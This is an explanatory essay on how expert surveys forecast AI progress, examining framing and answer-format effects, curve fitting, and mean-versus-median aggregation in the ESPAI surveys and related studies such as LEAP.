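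Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, took nearly the opposite approach to ESPAI's task question. His respondents first marked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The 200 AI researchers marked 31 on average, and the 101 robotics experts marked 29. They then estimated when a computer could match or beat an ordinary person at most professions. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the robotics experts, so thinking about 70 occupations had evidently not pushed their estimates into the next century. Those dates are close to ESPAI's 2016 forecast for tasks (2061) and more than seventy years before its forecast for occupations. One reason may be that Walsh asked about "most" professions, so respondents didn't have to estimate when the last one would be automated. He also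 offered a fixed menu of dates, with nothing specific after 2100, which may have made the answers earlier.

In their 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*) asked two groups about different thresholds. A new sample estimated when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A smaller group, who had taken part in the 2016 ESPAI, were asked about every task, in that survey's original wording.

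| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI researchers | Most professions | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 101 robotics experts | Most professions | 2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | The same people | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 conference authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
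| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 49 people from the 2016 ESPAI | Every task | 2076 |

The 16-year gap between the last two rows may not come only from the words "every task", because the 49 people in the last row could have been more cautious than the new sample to begin with. Zhang and colleagues also reanalysed all the 2016 answers with their own method and got 2058 for every task, two years earlier than the new sample's forecast for the easier milestone. The stricter wording therefore delays the forecast or has no effect, depending on which pair of numbers one compares.

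Comparisons between surveys often can't isolate the effect of wording, because the people, the year, the answer format and the method of averaging can all change along with it. Walsh took his definition from Müller and Bostrom, whose respondents gave a median of 2040 in 2012 and 2013. With almost the same wording, his AI researchers gave a date 21 years later. He points out that the largest group in the earlier survey came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, where one would expect enthusiasts. ESPAI assigned its respondents to the two questions at random, so differences like these can't explain the gap between 2047 and 2116.

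### The case for a real difference

The researchers may have believed both answers. If they took a "task" to be a well-defined piece of work, such as one of the hotel night manager's duties, it would be consistent to expect machines to master every task long before every job.

This implies that a job should get a later date than the hardest tasks within it. AI research provides a test, since it is the one job that all the respondents know firsthand. They expected AI to be able to fine-tune a language model within ten years, replicate a published machine learning study in 12, and run a new study and write a publishable paper in 19. They expected the whole job to take more than 27 years. That order is easy to defend, because researchers also have to choose a question worth asking, and the survey supplied the question for the paper. But part of the difference must come from the standards, since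 the paper only had to be good enough for a leading conference, while the job required machines to work better and more cheaply than human researchers.

The word "occupation" also didn't make the occupation group pessimistic about every job. The group expected machines to be able to do the work of retail salespeople and truck drivers fairly soon, and predicted long waits only for jobs that call for more judgement. The gap appeared in three editions with largely different respondents each time, as one would expect if it reflected a widely shared opinion, but a fault in the questions would reappear just as reliably.

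Adamczewski found that the probabilities individual respondents' curves give for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The answers on tasks never split so sharply. Researchers may disagree about whether certain occupations involve core work that machines won't be able to do this century.

A result from Gruetzemacher and colleagues counts against this view. They asked separately about a collection of specialised systems that could together do 99% of human tasks and a single, broadly capable system that could do the same. If combining abilities were a major obstacle, forecasts for the single system should have been much longer, but the median forecast for a 50% chance was 50 years in both cases. Doing a job takes somewhat more than combining abilities in one system, but that combination is a large part of it.

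If the difference is real, 2047 is the date for machines that can do any well-defined task but still can't do every job. People who use "human-level AI" to mean a machine that could replace any worker should then quote 2116.

### The case for a framing effect

The opposing view is that "every task" includes managing the hotel, so a respondent who leaves it out has answered an easier question than the one asked. On this view, the two milestones are the same, and the dates differ because each block of questions brought different things to mind.

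People are easiest to influence when they have no settled opinion, and their opinions about occupations look less settled than their opinions about tasks. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with authors from the newly added venues. The two groups' forecasts for all tasks differed by about three months, but their forecasts for all occupations differed by more than six years. People also skipped the question about AI researchers more often than any other in the survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 10% of those who saw it left it blank, compared with an average of 4% across the questions.

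Framing also explains why, in 2016, the long delay appeared only once researchers had to think of a last occupation. This is harder to explain by saying that jobs simply involve more than tasks, because most of the extra time should then already appear when researchers estimate when AI could do a single difficult job.

Respondents may have been thinking of jobs much harder to automate than AI research. But in 2023 the most common category of last occupation was computer and mathematical work, which includes AI research. Anyone who named a job in that category had just estimated a date for a very similar one, and should have given about the same date again. If the 91 people who did so gave much later dates the second time, the request to name a last occupation probably changed their estimates. If they repeated their first answers, the long delay must come from people who had other jobs in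 mind, which would strengthen the case for a real difference.

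## Does it matter whether experts give a year or a probability?

ESPAI's two answer formats ask about the same event, so a gap between their results can't reflect a difference in what is being forecast. The gap between tasks and occupations might, because a job may involve more than its tasks. Respondents give years in the fixed-probabilities format and probabilities in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues found that people who gave years for the task question in 2023 expected, on average, a 50% chance of machines mastering every task within 17 years. Those who gave probabilities put the same chance 34 years away. The first format alone would have produced a headline date of 2040, and the second 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining them.

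The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the task forecast between 2022 and 2023. The difference in format can't have caused that shift, because the team split respondents evenly between the formats in both editions. But someone comparing ESPAI with a survey that used only one format could easily mistake the effect of the format for a change of opinion.

### The gap in the raw answers

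The same gap appears in people's raw answers, before any curve fitting. For tasks in 2023, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance was 20 years, but the median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 30%.

These two medians ought to match. If the middle answer for a 50% chance is 20 years, half of the group expects to reach 50% within 20 years or sooner. Those people must also think that the chance of arrival within 20 years is at least 50%, so the middle probability for 20 years should be 50% as well. In symbols, if Fᵢ(t) is researcher i's probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and Qᵢ is the wait that the researcher gives for a 50% chance, then

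Qᵢ ≤ 20 exactly when Fᵢ(20) ≥ 50%.

The same reasoning applies at other points in the ranking of answers. Adamczewski lists the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the raw answers, and in several places the same probability appears in both formats. The table compares the waits in those places. "Optimistic" means the boundary of the most optimistic 15% of the group, and "sceptical" means the boundary of the most sceptical 15%.

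| Question | Position in the group | Chance | Wait, when people wrote years | Wait, when people wrote probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Optimistic | 50% | 7 years | 10 years |
| Tasks | Median | 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| Tasks | Median | 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| Tasks | Sceptical | 10% | 20 years | 40 years |
| Occupations | Optimistic | 10% | 10 years | 10 years |
| Occupations | Median | 10% | 40 years | 50 years |

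For tasks, giving probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast wait for both the median and the sceptical researcher, but added only three years for the optimistic one. For occupations, the two formats agree much better at a 10% chance but differ more at higher probabilities. Optimistic researchers gave a 50% chance within 20 years in one format and a 30% chance within 20 years in the other. Analysts therefore can't remove the effect by applying a fixed multiplier.

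The effect also appears for events that are closer and more clearly defined. Adamczewski's example is the retail salesperson's job, which researchers expected machines to be able to do fairly soon. Among those who gave years, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% within 20 years. About 85% of those who gave probabilities should then have put the chance at 20 years at 50% or higher, but their median answer was only 50%. Similarly, more than 85% of those who gave years expected the chance to reach 90% in less than 50 years, but the median probability given for 50 years was only 90%.

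Even so, researchers using the same format disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers for retail salespeople at 20 years ranged from 30% to 90%.

### Other editions and another survey

The effect also appeared before 2023. Grace and colleagues reported in 2017 that the format had changed the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 edition and in the pilot studies. In the 2016 medians for tasks, when people were asked for a year, their forecasts reached a 50% chance after 40 years, while people asked for a probability gave only 30% for the same date.

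The team also ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several traits contributes to the forecasts when the others stay the same. The format coefficient was −0.34 on the logarithm of the wait, so people who wrote years gave waits about 29% shorter. This evidence was fairly weak by itself (p = 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Region had a larger effect in the same regression.

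Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in 2019, when people who gave years forecast waits 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities. Their main sample forecast an easier milestone than ESPAI's, so the effect doesn't depend on ESPAI's demanding definition. In their regression on both survey features and respondents' backgrounds, the format was the only significant predictor of the length of the forecast wait. For the 2022 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues again report later forecasts from people who gave probabilities.

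The gap runs in the same direction in four surveys. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2016 and 2019 figures come from regressions on individual forecasts, while the 17 and 34 years for 2023 come from averaged curves. But the direction alone matters when comparing these results with other work. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that recent surveys about human-level AI had used the fixed-probabilities format, so those surveys probably produced earlier dates than ESPAI's mixture of formats would have.

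The gap also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Psychologists had described differences between the two formats before ESPAI began, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

### Possible causes

Random assignment shows that the format changes the answers, but not how. Several explanations are plausible, and no edition of ESPAI has included an experiment that distinguishes between them.

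People may treat the offered years as a scale. A researcher who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take 40 years to mean "the distant future" and give it a middling probability, with smaller ones for the nearer dates. If the survey had offered 20, 50 and 100 years, she might have given much the same three probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes something similar among medical experts estimating probabilities for patients with oesophageal cancer. They marked several estimates on a single line from 0 to 1, and seemed to space the marks so that they looked neat. This was an impression from one project, though, and the experts were marking a line instead of typing numbers.

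The years offered in ESPAI can't have completely determined the answers, because the median probabilities for tasks rose at all three dates between 2016 and 2023 even though the survey offered the same years. The question about tasks offers 40 years where the one about occupations offers 50, but comparing their answers can't isolate the effect of the years offered, because the questions also ask about different things.

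Anchoring on the first answer would explain why the two formats err in opposite directions. A respondent who gives years starts with the wait for a 10% chance, which is usually a small number. If she adjusts upwards too little from there, her later dates will be too early. A respondent who gives probabilities starts with the chance within 10 years, also a small number, and adjusting upwards too little makes the later probabilities too low and the forecast too late. The optimistic researchers in the occupation group fit this explanation well, since the formats agreed on their first answer and diverged on the next. The task group fits it badly, because its median wait for a 10% chance already differed between formats by a factor of two, and anchoring on the first answer can't affect that answer. Asking for the 90% date or the most distant year first would test the explanation directly.

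The fixed-probabilities format may also nudge doubters towards an earlier date. Asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will get there, and a person who disagrees has to type something like "never". In the fixed-years format, the same person can write 0% three times. This fits the task answers, where sceptics' answers differed more between formats than optimists' did. This effect can't be the main reason for the retail gap, because few researchers seem to have doubted that machines would eventually do that job. More than a quarter of those who wrote probabilities gave a 100% chance of it happening within 50 years.

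Mistakenly dividing 100% among the dates would also make forecasts look later. A researcher certain that a milestone will arrive within 40 years might write 20%, 30% and 50%, which analysts would read as only a 50% chance by year 40. The team's data cleaning would miss her answer unless she had also given falling probabilities for another question. Even if all the roughly 200 people who gave falling probabilities in 2023 were in the fixed-years half, they would make up only about 15% of it. This suggests the mistake was common enough to matter but probably too rare to lower a median from 50% to 30%.

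Experts favor round numbers, as the medians in both formats show, but this explains less of the gap between the formats than one might expect. Rounding moves some answers up and others down, so it produces a consistent gap only if people round mostly in one direction. Some people also write 50% to mean they have no idea, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones. At 20 years, that should have moved the fixed-years answers closer to the 50% implied by the other format, but their median was still 30%.

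### Percentages and "1 in X"

The form of the answer may matter even more when the probability is very small. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute also surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates and, according to Bridget Williams, largely from Britain and the United States. When asked for a percentage, these respondents gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and 2% that AI would be the cause.

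In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the team first showed people ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then estimated the probability of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

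| Event by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

According to the first answer, extinction this century is 15,000 times as likely as being killed by lightning, while according to the second it is one-fiftieth as likely. A government that believed the first answer would presumably make preventing extinction its top priority, and one that believed the second might reasonably ignore the risk.

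The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which was responsible. The examples alone could have had a strong effect. The median for extinction was close to the figure for a newborn becoming president, as though people had looked down the list for something that felt about as unlikely. To separate the causes, a survey would need one group that saw the rare events but answered in percentages, and another that answered "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

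Percentages below 1% need awkward decimals, and the lightning figure would be about 0.0003%. With "1 in X", however, a larger number means a smaller risk, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites research in which readers got this backwards and took 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. If some of the graduates made that mistake, they may have written a large number because they thought the danger was large, so the lower estimates aren't necessarily better.

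The superforecasters and experts in the tournament never answered in the "1 in X" form. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject. That is a reasonable guess, but an effect a thousand times weaker could still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

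### Does this undermine the AI researchers' 5%?

AI researchers have also given a median of 5% when ESPAI asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similar. If they answered as the graduates did, some of them might have meant a far smaller number. Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts *FAQ* for thinking this is unlikely to be a big problem.

Grace first considers rounding. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too meant tiny numbers. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for small fractions of a percent, but correcting them wouldn't change the median.

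This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but it is less convincing against the broader worry, because the graduates also gave a median of 5% when they answered in percentages, and the same sample later gave 1 in 15 million. Few of them can have had the smaller number in mind and rounded it up to 5%. More likely, they had no settled number and chose 5% to express "unlikely but worth worrying about" on a scale from 0 to 100. AI researchers who had never thought much about extinction could have done the same.

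Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and the graduates weren't experts. Even if the effect were widespread, someone would still have to show that the low answers were more reliable than the usual ones.

Her remaining argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk don't give lower estimates. In 2023 the median was 9% among those who had given the question a lot of thought and 5% among those who had given it little. The first group would already have seen extinction set beside other rare events, so if seeing such risks together drastically lowered people's estimates, their numbers should have been low. This counts against the idea that 5% is just what people write before they have thought properly. But worry also leads people to think about a subject, so the group that had thought most may have contained more worried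 people from the start. A survey that randomly assigned AI researchers to answer in percentages or as "1 in X" would give better evidence than either of these comparisons.

### Extinction questions with similar answers

In ESPAI, changing the description of the catastrophe affected answers much less than changing the answer format affected dates. In 2023, almost all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and later one of three more specific questions, chosen at random.

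| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same outcome because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

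The medians of 5% and 10% exaggerate the difference between the two wordings. Respondents favoured round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half of the group gives 10% or more. With the broad question 47% of people did so, and with the question about losing control 51% did, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median. Chance could produce a four-point difference between groups of this size, although the medians differed in the same direction in 2022.

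When the question included the 100-year limit, the share of people who gave extinction a probability of at least 10% was six percentage points lower, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce here. The drop makes sense because extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time.

The general question differs most from the others, and it drew the lowest answers, even though respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and "extremely bad" outcomes include more than extinction. Respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have left less for the worst one, though the median was still 5%.

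The similar medians are partly to be expected, because the questions were similar. The three specific versions share most of their words, and everyone had already answered the general one, so a person who had written 5% there might well have written it again. Researchers' answers were fairly stable when the description of the disaster changed. But all four questions asked for percentages, so the results can't show whether the same researchers would have answered anything like 1 in 20 if the survey had asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

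## How do thousands of answers become one headline year?

Half of ESPAI's respondents give years and the other half give probabilities, so AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. The headline year, such as 2047 for tasks, is when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The team first has to clean the data. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2023 survey produced 17,793 sets of answers about milestones. They discarded 568 sets because they were incomplete and 555 because the probabilities fell for later years, along with smaller numbers for other faults. They corrected some other answers, such as changing 2033 to 10 when a respondent had typed it into a box meant for a number of years. They recorded "never" as 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they had used the longest wait that anyone else had given. The exact number made no difference to the results,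 which makes sense, because a person who expects a milestone in a million years and one who expects it in 100 million both give it practically no chance this century.

### A curve from three points

For a single question in a single format, Adamczewski thinks it may be better to report the raw answers and skip the curves. But analysts need curves to combine the two formats and to compare editions of the survey, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one and 2043 in the next. Respondents only entered numbers and never saw the curves that analysts drew from them.

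ESPAI uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. The probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx.

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) makes sure it ends at 100%. For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the three points. If the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, it minimises

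(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

A gamma curve has only two numbers to adjust, so it can generally pass through two points but not three. The invented researcher gave 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 60 years for 90%. A curve with a k of about 1.5 and a θ of about 17 years passes through her first two points, but it reaches 90% after roughly 53 years instead of 60, and at 60 years it gives 93%. The computer can spread this error over all three points but can't remove it.

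An error of three percentage points is harmless, but Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he checked. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. In the worst cases, the curve exactly matched the 50% point and either the 10% or the 90% point, but missed the remaining one entirely.

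Adamczewski blames the squared differences, which count a miss of five percentage points equally whether it happens near 50% or near 99%. Near 99%, five points can separate a serious doubt from almost none. He recommends minimising the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))].

This measure rises steeply when a curve gives near certainty where someone answered 90%. He also replaced the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass through all three points exactly, and tried other standard families such as the Weibull distribution.

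None of these changes had much effect on the combined forecast. Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. Part of the reason is probably that the forecast averages probabilities, which limits the effect of each bad fit. Moving one person's probability from 90% to 99.98% changes the odds enormously but adds only about ten percentage points. Even if 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

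### Mean and median

The way analysts combine the curves matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean probability at each year, so with n respondents the combined curve is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the headline year is the one in which F̄(t) reaches 50%. The alternative is to take the median probability at each year. The table compares the two methods for three invented respondents.

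| Year | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 54% | 4% | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| 2040 | 84% | 16% | 8% | 36% | 16% |
| 2050 | 96% | 36% | 18% | 50% | 36% |
| 2060 | 99% | 50% | 25% | 58% | 50% |
| 2070 | 99% | 66% | 30% | 65% | 66% |
| 2080 | 100% | 80% | 36% | 72% | 80% |
| 2100 | 100% | 95% | 45% | 80% | 95% |

The mean reaches 50% in 2050, since (96 + 36 + 18)/3 = 50. The median is always the moderate's probability here, and it reaches 50% in 2060. The choice of method therefore moves the headline year by ten years, although the three people's answers haven't changed. It also changes how confident they seem, since the mean takes 70 years to climb from 20% to 80% and the median takes about 38.

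If the sceptic instead answers "never", the median doesn't change, but the mean drops to 44% in 2050 and doesn't reach 50% until just after 2060. The mean can't rise above 67%, because a third of the group stays at zero.

A good argument for the mean is that it gives weight to minorities who might be right. If a reader considers each of the three equally likely to be right, the probability of the milestone by 2030 is a third of 54%, plus a third of 4%, plus a third of 2%, which is 20%. The median is 4%, and would still be 4% if the optimist were certain. But a few people who never go above 0% can hold down the mean forecast for centuries ahead, even if they typed their answers without much thought.

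The mean also barely changes when a small probability becomes a tiny one. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer to convert probabilities to odds and take their geometric mean, which gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. This method doesn't work for ESPAI, because a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

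Analysts can avoid this by capping extreme forecasts, but the result depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that the plain mean of the ESPAI curves behaves roughly like the geometric method with every forecast capped at about 10% and 90%. He considers that cap extreme because the survey itself asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

He chose the median, but reports "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. Its attraction for him is that it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities at each year or years at each probability. He suspects that this is a theorem but hasn't proved it. For an odd number of respondents with steadily rising curves, the proof is short. Let Qᵢ be the year in which person i's curve reaches 50%. The median probability in year t is at least 50% exactly when most people have Fᵢ(t) ≥ 50%. Those are the same people who have Qᵢ ≤ t, so the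 median of the Qᵢ is also no later than t. The same reasoning works for any other probability. (With an even number, the usual rule of averaging the two middle values can make the answers differ slightly.)

A single extreme answer can dominate the mean. If one of three people answers "never" and analysts enter that as 100 million years, the mean wait is more than 33 million years, whatever the other two answer.

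In the real data, as in the table, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. Adamczewski found this for tasks, for all occupations and for each of the four separate jobs. The choice between mean and median changes the 20% and 80% dates a great deal, but it hardly changes the 50% dates for tasks and for occupations because the two curves cross near that level.

### One forecast from both questions

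Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, which AI Impacts had always kept separate. More than twice as many people had answered the task question, so he drew repeatedly from the occupation answers until both groups had equal weight. He then fitted his flexible curves and took medians. The table compares the result with his re-run of the original method.

| Answers used | Curves | Combined by | 20% | 50% | 80% |
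|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled dates for 20% and 50% fall between those for tasks and those for occupations. But the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the forecast for tasks alone, even though half of its weight comes from people who gave much later dates. Adding more sceptical answers can't by itself bring a date forward, so the use of medians must be responsible.

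For the same reason, the pooled forecast looks more certain than either of the others. It rises from 20% to 80% over 55 years, compared with 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations. Readers could easily conclude from the shorter range that the experts were surer than AI Impacts had reported, but it comes from the same answers.

The 50% date of 2073, by contrast, is almost entirely the result of pooling the task and occupation answers. Medians alone would have left the date close to 2047 for tasks and close to the official 2116 for occupations. The 2073 date also depends on giving the two wordings equal weight. Otherwise, task answers would have made up about 69% of the pool and the date would have been earlier. Equal weighting is reasonable when nobody knows which wording is better, but it has no stronger justification.

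### Narrow bands and wide disagreement

The graphs published with each edition show a thin band around the averaged curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. Analysts make this band by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculating the average curve. They repeat this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages. It shows how much the average might have differed if other people had happened to respond.

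A large survey can measure an average precisely even when its respondents hardly agree on anything. Suppose that people's probabilities for a certain year have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 1,714 respondents, the standard error of the average is

30 / √1,714 ≈ 0.7 points,

so the 95% band extends about 1.4 points either side. With the 461 people who answered the task question in 2022, it would have extended about 2.7 points, so the larger sample alone would have narrowed the band by almost half.

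The individual answers covered a far wider range. Among those asked in 2023 for the chance that machines would master all tasks within 20 years, the most sceptical 15% said 4% or less and the most optimistic 15% said 75% or more. Adamczewski writes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the entire graph, so he shades the middle half instead. In his pooled forecast, that half lies between 1% and 60% in 2048, and between 25% and 100% in 2103.

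He believes the survey's authors understood their confidence interval, and the original graphs include a random selection of individual curves. But a casual reader sees a thick line with a thin band around it and may conclude that experts broadly agree.

Researchers may underestimate the disagreement too. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report asking 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Some of those who said "not much" were presumably right, since some forecasts have to be near the middle. But the forecasts are so spread out that a typical answer is hard to define, and many researchers must be further from their colleagues than they think.

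Some of the spread in Adamczewski's graph comes from how the questions were asked rather than from disagreement between people. His pool mixes two questions and two answer formats, and the choice of question and the choice of format each shift the answers by decades. Two researchers with identical views could appear far apart because one answered the question about all tasks with years and the other answered the question about all occupations with probabilities. He acknowledges this in a footnote, saying that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

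### One figure or two?

Adamczewski argues for a single pooled figure because he thinks one headline number will spread no matter what, and publishing two mostly lets readers choose the one that matches what they already believe. When he checked a sample of papers citing the survey, most of those that gave either date gave only the date for tasks, which suggests that readers do drop one of the two. He has "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement.

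The main objection to the pooled forecast of 2073 is that it may not be a forecast of any event. Suppose machines master every task in 2050 and every occupation in 2095. Someone could then check the task forecast against 2050 and the occupation forecast against 2095, but would have no date for checking the pooled one.

Adamczewski describes the milestone as the automation of "all tasks or occupations", but this doesn't solve the problem. If "or" means whichever comes first, the 50% date can't be later than the one for tasks alone, which is around 2047. The pooled forecast gives only a 20% chance by 2048 and doesn't reach 50% until 2073, which is too late. If the phrase means that both have happened, the 50% date can't be earlier than the one for occupations, which is after 2100, so 2073 is too early.

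The objection is much weaker if the two questions describe the same milestone, because they are then two flawed ways of asking about one date. Adamczewski takes this view. He adds that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats, which also disagree by decades, and argues that anyone who rejects pooling on principle should reject that too.

He is right that the published 2047 is itself a pooled figure, but it pools two answer formats, a year and a probability, which are certainly two ways of describing one event. Pooling the questions about tasks and occupations requires an opinion on how the two are related, which Grace and colleagues call "debatable" in the preprint.

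Even if both wordings describe the same milestone, combining them doesn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate. If respondents misread one of the questions, their mistake affects the pooled date. That date also depends on which questions the survey included. If AI Impacts had added a third wording, such as one about machines that can replace any team of workers, and given it equal weight, the headline year would probably have changed even if every researcher's views had stayed the same. If opinion is as unstable as the footnote suggests, no method of averaging will reveal a settled view.

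Grace and colleagues write of their own results that if unimportant changes of wording can shift the answers so much, even the combined answer to one question may be a poor guide. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

AI Impacts welcomed the reanalysis without adopting its headline. In its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024), Ben Weinstein-Raun, one of the survey's authors, recommended the reanalysis to anyone interested in how to analyse and present expert estimates. According to Adamczewski, the group also plans to use his code for later editions. For the old analysis, someone had to run notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. But the journal article that the team published in October 2025, ten months after the reanalysis, still gives 2047 and 2116 separately and uses gamma curves and means.

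People can also use a pooled figure to support one side of an argument. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) reposted parts of the reanalysis and offered a bet to people who expect advanced AI much sooner than the median expert does. The title is fair to readers who had seen only the 2047 figure, but someone who had seen only 2116 could have used the same reanalysis to say that experts' timelines were 43 years shorter than they had been told.

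A pooled forecast is least misleading when it appears with the two separate forecasts, which Adamczewski also wants to keep available. It is then a reasonable summary of the survey responses, though the separate forecasts are still more useful to a reader who needs to know when machines could do a particular kind of work.

### What the headline could say

Adamczewski advises against publishing the 50% year alone, and his suggested summaries leave out 2073. In the fullest one, the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, followed by the range for the middle half of experts for each date. In a shorter one, he describes full automation as unlikely to be feasible by 2048 (20%) but probable by 2103 (80%). For readers who need something simpler, he suggests saying that full automation will most likely become feasible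 between those two years.

He admits that "the median expert" is a simplification, because the survey didn't ask anyone about 2048 or 2103. Those years come from the fitted curves, and he says rounding them to 2050 and 2100 would lose nothing of value.

The simplest version has a more serious drawback, which is that a reader who sees only the two years wouldn't know that the pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible before 2048. "Most likely" is still accurate, because the forecast gives a 60% chance of it happening between 2048 and 2103.

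## What happens when experts choose among scenarios or predict a panel's verdict?

ESPAI asks when a single milestone will arrive. For one question in LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute instead described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030, which it called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked respondents to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. It did not ask which scenario the respondents themselves expected.

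Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, leaving 49% for moderate. Their panel had 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Within a month of publication, critics persuaded the team to change its description of the 23%.

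### The three scenarios

The table shows part of each scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used the same three scenarios.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes quick, incremental advances | Does years of research in months or less |
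| Freelance programming | Handles about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Need only a publisher's normal editing | Could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
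| Housework | Robots in some homes make coffee and load the dishwasher, slowly and with some help | Robots do this in any American home, as fast as most people | Robots do this in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

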